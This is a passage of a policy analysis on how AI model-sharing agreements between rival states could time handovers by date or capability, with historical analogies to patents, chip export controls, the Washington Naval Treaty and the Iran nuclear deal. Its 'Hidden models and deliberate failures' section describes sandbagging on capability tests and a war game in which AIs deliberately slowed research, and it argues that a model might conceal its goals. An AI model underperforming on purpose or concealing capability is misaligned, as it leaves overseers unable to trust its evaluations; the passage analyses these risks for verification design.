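Any delay, however it is measured, affects only those who can't get a similar model elsewhere. In Commey's mathematical model, a strong rival might develop its own version, steal the weights, distil the leader's model, buy access through a middleman or use a third country's release. Commey gives each route a constant chance of success per unit of time and adds the rates together. If two routes would each take a year on average, a rival pursuing both would therefore succeed through one of them in six months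 on average.

For a sharing agreement, the useful number is the chance that the recipient still lacks an equivalent model at the handover. This chance is e^(−λL), where λ is the combined rate per year and L is the delay in years. Commey's illustrative rate for a sophisticated adversary is 0.95, which means getting an equivalent takes a little over a year on average. At that rate, the chance that the recipient still lacks one after twelve months is 39%. If the average were six months, close to China's recent lag, the chance would be 14%. The constant rate is crude because it assumes a rival that is still behind is as likely to catch up in the first week as in any later week, and it ignores any change in the rates as AI research speeds up.

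People with fewer ways to get a substitute for a withheld model wait longer for one. In Commey's baseline, ordinary defenders, such as the many independent maintainers of widely used software, take 1.43 years on average to find a substitute. Withholding a model from everyone then gives sophisticated attackers a head start over defenders. A worldwide twelve-month rule would probably hold back small countries more than the rival it targets. Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything immediately, since open release also helps less skilled attackers and can't be undone.

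A delay can still buy safety if selected defenders get the model early and use the time well. They have to put their protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the wider release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance that they succeed is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

At Commey's baseline, where defenders need about five months on average, a one-year window works about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and the adversary needs three months, it works 11% of the time, and even an endless window would work no more than one time in nine. Commey writes that "calendar time can conceal a nearly empty window." These rates are assumed, not measured, but a leader that wants the delay to protect its own networks may well gain more by patching them faster than by bargaining for extra months.

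## How could the schedule follow capability instead, alone or combined with dates?

Under a capability-based schedule, the leader hands over a model when its lead reaches an agreed size, however long that takes. The agreement could state that size in index points, in model generations, as a ratio of effective compute, or as the distance between two named abilities. With any of these measures, the delay would usually shorten when progress speeds up, unlike with a fixed date. They differ in who has to measure what, and in how easily the leader can cheat.

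### What would trigger a handover

The most direct rule sets a maximum gap on an index such as the ECI. The limit could be 14 points, which is how much the top score rises in a year at the recent pace. Whenever the leader finishes a model that scores more than 14 points above the best one it has shared, it must share another that brings the gap back within the limit. Suppose this rule had covered public models and the recipient had o3, which scores 147.1. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with a score of 162.5, the gap would have reached 15.4 points, and the leader would have had to share a model scoring at least 148.5. GPT-5, which scores 150, would have qualified, ten months after its release.

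The exact wording matters because models arrive in steps. A similar-sounding clause might instead release each model once the leader has one that is 14 points better, but this would guarantee the leader a minimum lead without setting a maximum. Under that clause, Fable 5's arrival would have triggered the release of o3 but not GPT-5, and the recipient would have stayed more than 15 points behind for the rest of the summer.

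Both versions compare the leader's models only with each other, so nobody has to test the recipient's models. If those counted, the recipient could get a handover early by making its models look weak. Somebody still has to test the leader's best model soon after training ends. Epoch AI does this for public models, but a treaty would need a testing body that both states trusted, with access to unreleased models.

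The gap could also be measured in model generations, which would require no capability tests. Under a two-generation gap, the leader would have to share its fourth generation when it finished its sixth. If a new generation came out every eight months, each model would be 16 months old when shared. If automated research cut that interval to two months, the delay would fall to four months.

The problem with counting generations is that the leader decides when a new one begins. It can call a much better model an update, or improve one model for years without naming a successor. The size of each step also varies, as the unusually large jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 showed. A lag set in generations would adjust if models came out more often, but not if the jumps between them grew.

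If the schedule used a ratio of effective compute, the leader would have to hand over another model once it trained one with, say, ten times the effective compute of the last model it shared. At recent growth rates, that would take about a year. Auditors could estimate part of this ratio from the chip logs that Dean and Larsen propose, which convert hours on different chips into a common unit. But the logs don't record how efficient the algorithms are. If the new model used twice as many chip-hours and its algorithms were six times as efficient, the true ratio would be 12, which is over the limit, but auditors using only the logs would calculate a ratio of 2.

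To find the missing factor of six, auditors would have to train small models with the old and new methods and compare the computing power each needs to reach the same score, which would require the leader to show them its most valuable secrets. This is a serious weakness, because in a software-driven takeoff almost all of the growth would come from algorithms. The measure does give early warning, since a company plans its large training runs in advance. A model also can't lower the ratio by failing a test.

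An agreement could also name particular abilities. For example, when one of the leader's models first completes AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, the leader might owe the recipient a model that gets halfway. This would tie the schedule to something a rival fears. The United States already assesses AI models for one such ability, hacking, through a classified government process set up by executive order EO 14409, which the Federation of American Scientists describes in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Secrecy suits a domestic test because developers can't train for questions they haven't seen, but in a sharing agreement the recipient would have to trust the leader's government about the results.

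Some of the most important abilities have no test. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Rivals would want to know when the leader had one, but only the company knows which it would choose, and it never has to make that choice. Lifland et al. say it is unclear which finite time horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder.

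### A small gap can still be a dangerous one

All of these triggers control how far ahead the leader is, but they don't determine whether a model is safe to hand over. If a twelve-month delay had started when Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, a rival would get that model's weights, and its hacking ability, in April 2027. By then defenders may have fixed the flaws the model can find, and the rival may have an equivalent of its own. If neither has happened, the delay will not have made the model safer to share.

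An absolute limit, under which the leader never shares a model above a set danger level, would deal with this, but it can conflict with the promise to keep the gap small. Suppose the danger level is 170 points and the permitted gap is 14. Once the leader passes 184, the agreement both requires it to share a model above 170 and forbids it from doing so. The leader can comply with both clauses only by stopping at 184. In general, a sharing limit of D and a gap limit of G cap the leader's models at D + G, so a state that signs both has accepted a limit on its own models.

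Lifland and colleagues would eventually base the limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would set a maximum. Their example is a chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe below 1% a month, which would still allow about 11% over a year. A company with a strong safety case could keep advancing, and competitors would have a reason to agree on safer methods even if these were less efficient.

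They call this their best guess at the ideal regime for a single country, but warn that risk assessment is subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse it. The problem is worse between rivals, because each has an interest in judging the other's models dangerous and its own safe.

### AI breakout time

A proposal published online in September 2026 bases the limit on "breakout time", a term from nuclear policy for how long a state would need to build a bomb once it decided to. The former nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more. AI breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. Under the proposal, an AI is dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or lets people carry out attacks with biological weapons.

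Regulators would choose the breakout time and calculate the capability limit from it. If danger begins at D points and a rogue team could advance by r points a year, a breakout time of B years puts the limit at D − r × B. For example, if danger begins at 180 points and the breakout time is two years, an advance of 14 points a year puts the limit at 152, slightly above GPT-5, while 42 points a year puts it at 96, far below GPT-4.

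The reason to count in time is that better models speed up research. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability will take less time than going from 60% to 80%, so a limit that looks comfortably low may be only months from danger.

The proposal asks for a breakout time of at least two to three years. It describes its estimates as very uncertain and aims for a nominal three years so that the true figure is at least one, which would give slow institutions time to react. But it also estimates that fully self-improving AI is only one or two years away at current rates. Even a two-year breakout time would therefore require reducing existing capabilities, and the proposal suggests destroying the weights of GPT-6 and some other recent models. Restricting chips is an alternative, since a stronger model with half as many chips might have the same breakout time as a weaker one. Regulators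 could also lower the limit if somebody leaked a better algorithm.

In a sharing agreement, breakout time would differ between recipients. A state with a fifth of the leader's chips would probably need longer to turn a given model into a dangerous one, so the leader could share a better model with it. But estimates of breakout time would be hard to agree on. Nuclear inspectors can weigh a stock of enriched uranium and work out how much more a bomb needs. For AI, the estimate depends on how quickly models could improve their successors, and forecasters disagree about whether that process would speed up or stall.

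### A ceiling that rises for both sides

The most detailed plan for a ceiling is *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The scenario is mainly a recommendation, called Plan A. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, the AI Futures Project puts its arrival in 2030.

*Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the plan's central mechanism, a capability ceiling that two governments raise together, at the same rate. Companies in both countries train their models under this ceiling, and everyone in the world can use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops at roughly the level of the best human experts, and it stays there while researchers work out how to make more capable models safe.

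Under Plan A, all AI research is public and the leader can't go above the ceiling, so followers catch up without needing handovers and the gap in models shrinks towards zero. That is a much larger concession than a fixed gap, which lets the leader stay ahead indefinitely. The United States still keeps its advantage in chips, as Kokotajlo points out in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

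Enforcement would rely mostly on counting chips. Both states would register their chips and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can inspect. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project running on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. This is also a breakout time, and it gives the two governments a reason not to leave the ceiling in place forever.

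Plan A is vaguer about how governments would agree on where to set the ceiling. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points to an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after deployment. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree to a ban. The critique objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this sort of contest with a procedure. In reply, one of the scenario's creators offered to adopt any better structure that worked, and argued that muddling through with full transparency would still be better than the present situation.

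Plan A also recommends some earlier steps for the United States alone. One is to limit the gap between the models that AI companies use internally and the ones the public can use. The critique describes this as a gap in "intelligence" and gives no scale or number. For another, more precise step, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give the example of requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and development.

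The choice between months and points would matter as much for companies' internal models as it does between states. If companies could use a model internally for at most three months before release, their hidden lead could reach 3.5 points if capability grew by 14 points a year, and 35 points if it grew by 140. A limit in points would cap the lead at any rate of progress, but somebody would have to test the internal models.

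Either form would help a rival judge how far behind it is, because the rival can test public models itself. If internal models can be at most 5 points better than public ones, and a rival's best model is 5 points behind the best public model, the rival is at most 10 points behind the best internal model.

### Hidden models and deliberate failures

A trigger based on test scores is useless if the leader doesn't declare its best model. Existing law may not help much. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that American and European rules in 2025 focused on systems offered to outside users, and that ambiguity about the rules' scope could let internal systems escape oversight. A sharing agreement would have to cover every model the leader trains, including those it doesn't release.

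Finding undeclared models would take far more access than evaluators have now. Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that in METR's recent work with AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance by its connection to the risk of a model acting against its developers' wishes. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. During METR's first test from inside a company, one employee worked alone for three weeks and couldn't give his manager any hint of how it was going. If companies are this guarded with an independent evaluator they have chosen to work with, they are unlikely to be more open with inspectors from a rival state.

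Kokotajlo suggests that Chinese auditors could get around this by bringing a device containing Chinese AIs into an American data centre. The AIs would read all the activity there and report only whether the company had broken a rule, and then the auditors would destroy the device. American auditors would do the same in China. Kokotajlo says the technology for this doesn't really exist yet.

Chip records make it harder to hide a large training run, so the effective-compute trigger is the best protected of the four against a secretly trained new model. Chip records help less if the leader greatly improves an existing model with a little extra training.

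The leader could also declare a model but make it do badly on the tests, which researchers call "sandbagging". It might train the model to fail certain questions or give it too little computing power during the tests. The second method requires no tampering with the model, and tests of GPT-5.3 Codex showed that a smaller token budget can make a model look much weaker. The agreement would therefore have to let the testers set the budget, and preferably let them train the model further to see whether hidden ability appeared.

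A model might also choose to hold back. In one of the AI takeoff war games that Kokotajlo's group runs, the players' AIs deliberately slowed their research because they couldn't work out how to make their successors loyal to them. A human player made that decision, so it is evidence only of what people find plausible. But Kokotajlo argues that a capable model with its own goals might understand its situation and conceal the problem for as long as it needed to. A score from such a model would mislead both the leader and the recipient.

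Sharing provides a check that ordinary arms control lacks, because the recipient eventually gets the model. It can repeat the tests with as much computing power as it likes, and a score 10 points higher than the leader reported would be good evidence of cheating. The weight fingerprint described earlier would confirm that this was the model originally tested. When the delay is a few months and progress is slow, this check should deter most sandbagging. During a takeoff, however, the leader might expect to be beyond punishment by the time the recipient found out.

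### Uneven skills and worn-out tests

The gap on an overall index can stay within its limit while the gap in one skill exceeds it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives doubling times of seven months for AI's capabilities in software development and five months in cybersecurity. If two states agreed that the leader could be at most four times ahead, the delay would be 14 months if they measured software development and 10 months if they measured cybersecurity.

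An agreement could limit the leader's lead in each skill and require a handover as soon as any limit is exceeded. But a file of weights can't be divided by subject. If the leader gets too far ahead in mathematics, the model it shares to close that gap also transfers its hacking ability. Listing more skills would make transfers more frequent and more likely to include something the leader would have refused to share. A better arrangement might be a single index for the general gap, plus one or two separate limits for skills such as hacking that both governments regard as military.

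Tests that have become too easy usually favour the leader, because once its score stops rising, no further handovers fall due, even though the real gap may be growing. To prevent this, the testing body has to keep adding harder questions. But new results shift old scores, so a recalculation could suddenly create or cancel an obligation. The agreement could reduce this risk by using one version of the index for a year at a time and testing the most recently shared model and the leader's newest one together on each new version.

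For domestic rules, Lifland and colleagues suggest an index like the ECI that includes some private benchmarks, so that companies can't train for the questions. Two rival states would have to decide who writes those questions. Each could write half and keep its half secret until the test, though each would probably choose subjects that would give the result it wanted.

Other measures have no upper limit. The forecasters who defined the automated coder now prefer to track how much AI speeds up a company's own programmers, and they also use revenue. Neither is a good basis for a treaty. The company would report the speedup itself, and it could lower its revenue by selling less and keeping more of its computing power for research, which is what a rival would worry about.

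Even honest testers will disagree, which weakens an agreement that relies on their judgement. A commenter on the critique of Plan A compares this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch and everyone knows that it can. Deterrence would be much less stable if the only sign of a launch were a verdict from a panel of experts known for disagreeing. A date is more like radar because everyone can see when it has passed, which is a good reason to keep one in the agreement.

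### Combining a date with a gap

A mixed rule can rely on a date in ordinary times and on measurement when progress speeds up. The delay is the shorter of two periods: a fixed maximum, and the time it takes the leader to gain the largest permitted gap. It also has a minimum, to leave time for safety testing. With a 12-month maximum, a 14-point gap and a 2-month minimum, the delay in months is

L = max(2, min(12, 12 × 14/r)),

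where r is the speed of progress in points a year.

| Speed of progress | Delay that holds a 14-point gap | Delay under the mixed rule | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points a year | 24 months | 12 months | 7 points |
| 14 points a year | 12 months | 12 months | 14 points |
| 42 points a year | 4 months | 4 months | 14 points |
| 84 points a year | 2 months | 2 months | 14 points |
| 140 points a year | 1.2 months | 2 months | about 23 points |

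As long as progress is no faster than the recent 14 index points a year, the date alone determines the delay. The two sides only have to agree that progress hasn't sped up, so they don't need an exact score for every model. If it does speed up, they have to argue about the index, and the recipient then has a strong interest in measuring it properly.

Errors in the index also matter less when progress is faster. A three-point error, about the size of Epoch AI's revision to o3's score, changes the delay by two and a half months when the index rises 14 points a year, less than four weeks at 42 points, and about eight days at 140. So the capability clause is least precise in slow periods, when the date applies anyway.

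The delay has to change quickly when progress speeds up, though. Suppose progress suddenly jumps from 14 points a year to 42. To hold the gap at 14 points, the delay has to fall from twelve months to four over the next four months. If officials check the index only once a quarter and the jump comes just after a check, the gap reaches 21 points before anyone acts. If progress jumps to 140 points a year, the gap reaches 45. Monthly checks would limit the gap to about 16 points in the first case and 25 in the second.

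The agreement should say what happens while the testers disagree. If the twelve-month date applies until they settle, the leader gains by disputing every result during a takeoff, whereas the recipient gains by doing so if the two-month minimum applies. Because the leader controls most of the evidence, a stalemate should probably disadvantage it more than the recipient. For example, the agreement might cut the delay by a month for every two weeks a dispute lasts, down to the minimum.

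The maximum delay also disadvantages the leader when progress is slow. At 7 points a year, the gap is only half of what the agreement allows. The leader could ask for a rule without a maximum, which would make the delay 24 months at that pace. But the maximum protects the recipient, who could otherwise wait indefinitely if the tests stopped registering progress or the leader hid its best model.

Two months is also a short time to find out what a new model can do, warn defenders and fix the worst software flaws it can exploit. If a model turned out to be above the danger level, the leader would have to withhold it and, under the D + G calculation, stop building better ones. A longer minimum would make the testing more thorough and the gap larger. At 140 points a year, a four-month minimum would give a gap of 47 points.

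The time needed to get a model running also adds to the gap. If that takes four months on top of the two-month minimum, then at 140 points a year the recipient would be using a model 70 points weaker than the leader's best.

### When only a slower leader can hold the gap

Once progress passes 84 points a year, adjusting the delay can't keep the gap at 14 points, because the leader gains more than that during the two months of safety testing. Suppose progress jumps from 14 points a year to 140. The rule keeps the gap at 14 points for about five weeks, while the leader quickly hands over its older models. Then the delay reaches its two-month minimum, and the gap grows to 23 points within another four weeks. Better tests and more honest reporting wouldn't change this. The two sides could give up the safety testing, accept the larger gap or slow the leader down.

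Plan A would slow the leader down. If there is no intelligence explosion, Kokotajlo argues, a six-month lag is not that big a deal.

One way to slow the leader would be to limit the chips it can use for improving its models. In Dean and Larsen's example of how a company divides its computing power today, 64% goes to research that makes models more capable. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't expect that to be enough, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. A cap on chips would be useful in a sharing agreement because auditors can check it without judging how capable any model is. But it limits the gap only indirectly, since better algorithms would let the leader do more with its 15%.

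The mixed rule could instead include a ceiling that moves with the handovers. The leader would agree not to build any model more than 14 points above the best one it had already shared. If the recipient had a model scoring 160, the leader could go up to 174. It would then have to spend two months testing a better model and hand it over before going further. The faster it shared, the faster it could advance, up to a limit of 84 points a year, because each 14-point step would take at least two months. That limit is six times the pace since September 2024, so the ceiling would rarely restrict the leader except during a takeoff.

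## What have earlier rules based on dates or thresholds shown?

Nobody has tried a handover schedule for AI models, but governments have long used dates, ratios and moving thresholds to control who gets other technologies. Most of those rules had problems when the technology changed faster, or in a different direction, than policymakers had expected.

### Patents in fast and slow fields

Under patent law, an inventor publishes how an invention works and in return gets the sole right to exploit it for a fixed term, usually 20 years from the application. After that, anyone may use it. The term is the same however fast the field moves, so it works like a fixed delay.

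In practice, a patent's protection often ends before the patent expires. O'Donoghue, Scotchmer and Thisse (1998), in *Patent Breadth, Patent Life, and the Pace of Technological Progress*, studied industries in which firms keep improving on each other's products. They define "effective patent life" as the time until a patent expires or a competitor makes it worthless by selling something better that doesn't infringe it, whichever comes first.

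A simple illustration shows how much this depends on the pace of innovation. Suppose better, non-infringing products appear at random, λ times a year on average, and the legal term is T years. The average effective life is then

(1 − e^(−λT))/λ.

With a 20-year legal term, the effective life is nearly 16 years if a better product comes along every 40 years on average, and 8.6 years if one comes along every 10. If one comes along every two years, the effective life is also two years, and doubling the term to 40 years would make no noticeable difference.

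Lawmakers can also base an invention's protection on how much a competitor must improve on it. O'Donoghue and colleagues distinguish "lagging breadth", which protects against imitations, from "leading breadth", which protects against better products. With enough leading breadth, only a much better product avoids infringing the patent. If better products appear every year but only one in ten is good enough to avoid infringing, the patent's effective life is 8.6 years instead of one. *Patent Breadth, Patent Life and the Pace of Technological Improvement*, an earlier version of the paper, showed that leading breadth becomes necessary when ideas for improvements are frequent.

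O'Donoghue and colleagues compared very broad patents that have a limited term with narrow patents that have a very long term. A broad patent protects a product for its full legal term, because nothing displaces the product early. A narrow patent protects it only until a better product arrives. The broad patent is in effect a calendar rule and the narrow one a capability rule. They found that the broad, limited patent improves the spread of new products, while the long, narrow one has lower research costs.

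When AI progress is fast, a model shared after a year may be of little use to the recipient, just as a patent's expiry does little good once nobody buys the product.

Patents differ from delayed model sharing in when they disclose the invention. Competitors can read a patent long before it expires and start working on something better. The patent holder can accept this because a court can stop competitors from selling copies. Two rival states have no court above them, so a leader that published its methods on the first day would have only the rival's promise not to use them. The leader therefore has to keep both the methods and the model secret, and the recipient learns nothing while it waits.

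### American controls on chips and weights

For years, American export policy let rivals have technology that was a couple of generations old. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, called this a "sliding scale": what rivals could buy improved whenever American technology did. He rejected this approach for advanced chips and other foundational technologies, arguing that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

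A month later, the US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China according to their performance. Under a fixed performance limit, unlike a sliding scale, the best chip that China may buy stays the same while American chips improve, so China falls further behind, in both months and capability, until the government changes the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the Commerce Department, updated its technical limits in 2023 and added more controls in 2024.

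The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) extended export controls to model weights, requiring a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could get an exemption if they met security conditions. The Bureau would normally refuse licences to most other applicants. One of its reasons was that holding back the best weights gives people time to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards before it spreads. That reason would apply to any delay in sharing models.

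The limit could also rise as open-weight models improved. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. Nobody has a reason to steal a weaker model when a stronger one is free. Officials would test the best open-weight model on a set of widely used benchmarks and work out how many operations it would take to train a model that good. Closed models trained with fewer operations needed no licence. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes this as allowing the scale to "float upwards".

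This rule would do little to balance rival powers, though it looks like a capability-based sharing schedule. It lifts controls on a model only once a model at least as good is available to everyone, so it can't bring a follower any closer to the leader. In July 2026, for example, the release of Kimi K3 would probably have let American companies export the weights of GPT-5, which scores lower on the ECI, but China would already have had K3. Chinese developers could also have raised the limit themselves by publishing better models.

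The rule also used the number of computing operations as a proxy for capability. The Bureau called this proxy reasonable and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. But as algorithms improve, 10^26 operations produce a more capable model each year, so the same threshold would have allowed increasingly capable models through.

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because two days before the deadline of 15 May 2025 the new administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the announcement gave no timeline for the replacement.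 Nobody therefore knows whether officials could have kept the moving limit up to date, or whether companies would have classified their own models honestly.

### An 18-month lag that the rule does not mention

American policy has come closest to a fixed delay with Nvidia's H200 chip. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25% surcharge. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) describes this as a compromise between officials who opposed all sales of advanced chips and those who feared losing the market to Chinese firms. Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* reports that the administration justified the decision partly on the grounds that the H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chips.

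The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets fixed limits instead of that lag. It allows case-by-case approval of chips that score below 21,000 on its measure of processing performance, have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and were on sale in the United States when the rule came out on 15 January 2026. If nobody revises those terms for two years and Nvidia keeps improving its chips, the best chip that China can buy will be about three and a half years behind instead of 18 months.

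Shipments of a chip to China also may not exceed half the quantity American customers have received. That allowance will stop growing as American buyers move on to newer chips. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the exporter must show that the sale won't delay any American order.

China was less eager for older chips than the debate in Washington had assumed. It had already told its companies to stop buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, citing security concerns. American officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as approved, not shipped (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports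 to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

In August, China let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s under its own import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in the third quarter. It had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

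A state that receives older AI models might hesitate for similar reasons. It might fear hidden flaws in the weights, or worry that free foreign models would ruin its own developers. But it could store the files and use them only if it fell badly behind, so the models could serve as insurance even if it rarely ran them. Chips are less suitable as insurance because a buyer has to pay for every one and replace them as they age.

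In a little over three years, the United States went from wanting the largest possible lead to approving the sale of chips chosen partly because they were 18 months old. A rival would therefore want assurance that a sharing agreement could survive a change of government.

### Battleships by the ton

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that capped each power's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

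| Power | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan could therefore have 60% of the American tonnage in both classes. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives the ratio of capital ships for the United States, Britain and Japan as 15:15:10, which gave Japan two-thirds as many as the United States. Even for battleships, the size of the gap depended on whether it was measured by tonnage or by number of ships.

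The treaty combined this ratio with a date. With some listed exceptions, the signatories could not start building a capital ship until ten years after 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened. In 1930 the powers met again in London and agreed not to begin replacement ships from 1931 to 1936 either (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

Tonnage is a poor measure of fighting power if one navy's ships are much better, ton for ton, than another's, so the negotiators froze much of the quality as well. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an existing ship, but with few exceptions they couldn't change its side armour or main guns. The negotiators excluded fuel from the definition of a ship's weight to prevent disputes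 about how full its tanks were. There were no inspectors, but battleships were hard to hide, and each government had to tell the others when it laid a keel and how large the ship would be.

The chip-hour is a fairly good equivalent of the ton for AI, but AI has nothing like the frozen guns and armour, because developers constantly improve their algorithms and outsiders can't see the improvements. A ratio of chips between two states would therefore become less and less useful for judging how their models compare.

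After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, naval competition moved to the types of ship whose numbers were not limited. Warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a navy could have any number of them. The major navies then built cruisers right up to the permitted size. Something similar could happen if an AI agreement limited large training runs but not further training of existing models.

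The negotiators also had trouble judging a new technology. They classed every aircraft carrier that existed or was under construction in November 1921 as "experimental" and let its owner replace it at any age. They also let navies turn some unfinished battlecruisers into carriers instead of scrapping them. The ratio they had spent three months negotiating mainly covered battleships, but twenty years later carriers had replaced battleships as the most important ships in the Pacific war.

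The treaty did provide for revision. Any power could call a conference if circumstances changed enough to affect its security, and the United States had to arrange one after eight years to consider technical developments. That was probably quick enough for battleships, but it would probably be too slow for AI, since eight years ago OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2.

A power that wanted to leave the Washington Naval Treaty had to give two years' notice. Japan did so in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. Its replacement rules allowed about three years to build a capital ship, so a power that gave notice and started building only when the treaty ended would have given the others about five years' warning before the ship was finished. By contrast, the leader in an AI agreement could stop sending models in a day. At the recent pace, it would be a further 14 ECI points ahead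 within a year, unless the recipient could keep up on its own.

The treaty narrowed the gap by having the United States and Britain scrap old ships and abandon new ones, without giving any to Japan. In that respect, it resembles a limit on the leader's AI models more than a promise to share old ones.

### Iran's year of warning

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States estimated that Iran then needed two to three months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and its negotiators wanted to lengthen this breakout time to at least a year.

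The deal itself, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, sets limits on things that inspectors could count or weigh, not on breakout time. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, the IR-1. For 15 years, it could not enrich uranium above 3.67% (weapons need about 90%) or keep more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, measured as uranium hexafluoride gas.

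Breakout time is roughly the enrichment work remaining divided by the centrifuges' combined output, which is their number times the output of each. Stockpile limits kept the remaining work large, and centrifuge limits kept the pace slow. The type of centrifuge mattered as much as the number, because about 1,000 machines with five times the output could do the work of the earlier 5,060.

The deal let Iran continue research on better centrifuges, on a small scale at first. In July 2016 the Associated Press reported on a confidential Iranian plan for the years after the ten-year limit. From January 2027, Iran would replace its 5,060 machines with 2,500 to 3,500 newer ones, up to five times as efficient. Its enrichment capacity would more than double, though a government that counted only centrifuges would have thought the programme was shrinking. Iran's breakout time would fall to six months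 or less.

Critics considered the expiry dates the Iran nuclear deal's central flaw. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress before the deal was complete that Iran could wait about a decade for the main restrictions to end. Supporters replied that without a deal there would be no restrictions, that the limits on enriched uranium would last until 2031, and that some inspections would continue for longer. Iran had also promised never to seek nuclear weapons. Critics and supporters disagreed mostly about what would happen before the restrictions ended. The dates might not matter if Iran became less hostile or its rivals used the time well. But if Iran had better centrifuges by then and nothing else had changed, it would be closer to a bomb when the limits ended than when they began.

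The deal broke down long before its main limits were due to expire, so the argument was never settled. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, citing the expiry dates as one reason. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and in early 2023 an American defence official estimated its breakout time at about 12 days. The equipment limits lengthened the warning time while both sides kept to the deal, but they gave no protection if one side left.

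For AI, the effect of better centrifuges on breakout time is more worrying than the dispute about dates. Suppose two states limited a rogue project's chips so that it would need a year to build a dangerous model. At the recent pace, better software lets the same chips do roughly three times as much useful work each year. If the project could use those improvements, after one year its breakout time would fall to about four months with the same number of chips. Iran's negotiators could name the permitted type of centrifuge, but inspectors would find it much harder to hold a company to last year's algorithms.

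### Cheap copies and permanent transfers

In all of these cases, someone could take back part of what they had given, or at least stop supplying it. A court can enforce a patent until the day it expires. Nvidia can stop shipping chips, as it did in November, and the chips already delivered will wear out. Under the nuclear deal, Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad, and when the deal failed, the other states could restore sanctions.

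A leader can't take back a model it has handed over and can only withhold the next one. This matters more for safety than for the balance of power when progress is fast, because the old model soon falls far behind but can still help design a weapon if it could before. The Iranian case was partly similar, because bombing or dismantling centrifuges doesn't make engineers forget how to build them.

Because models are easy to copy, though, the leader can share one and still have it, so an AI agreement wouldn't have to divide up a limited stock. The H200 rule includes a quota and protects American orders because a country has one fewer chip for each one it gives away, as it would with ships.

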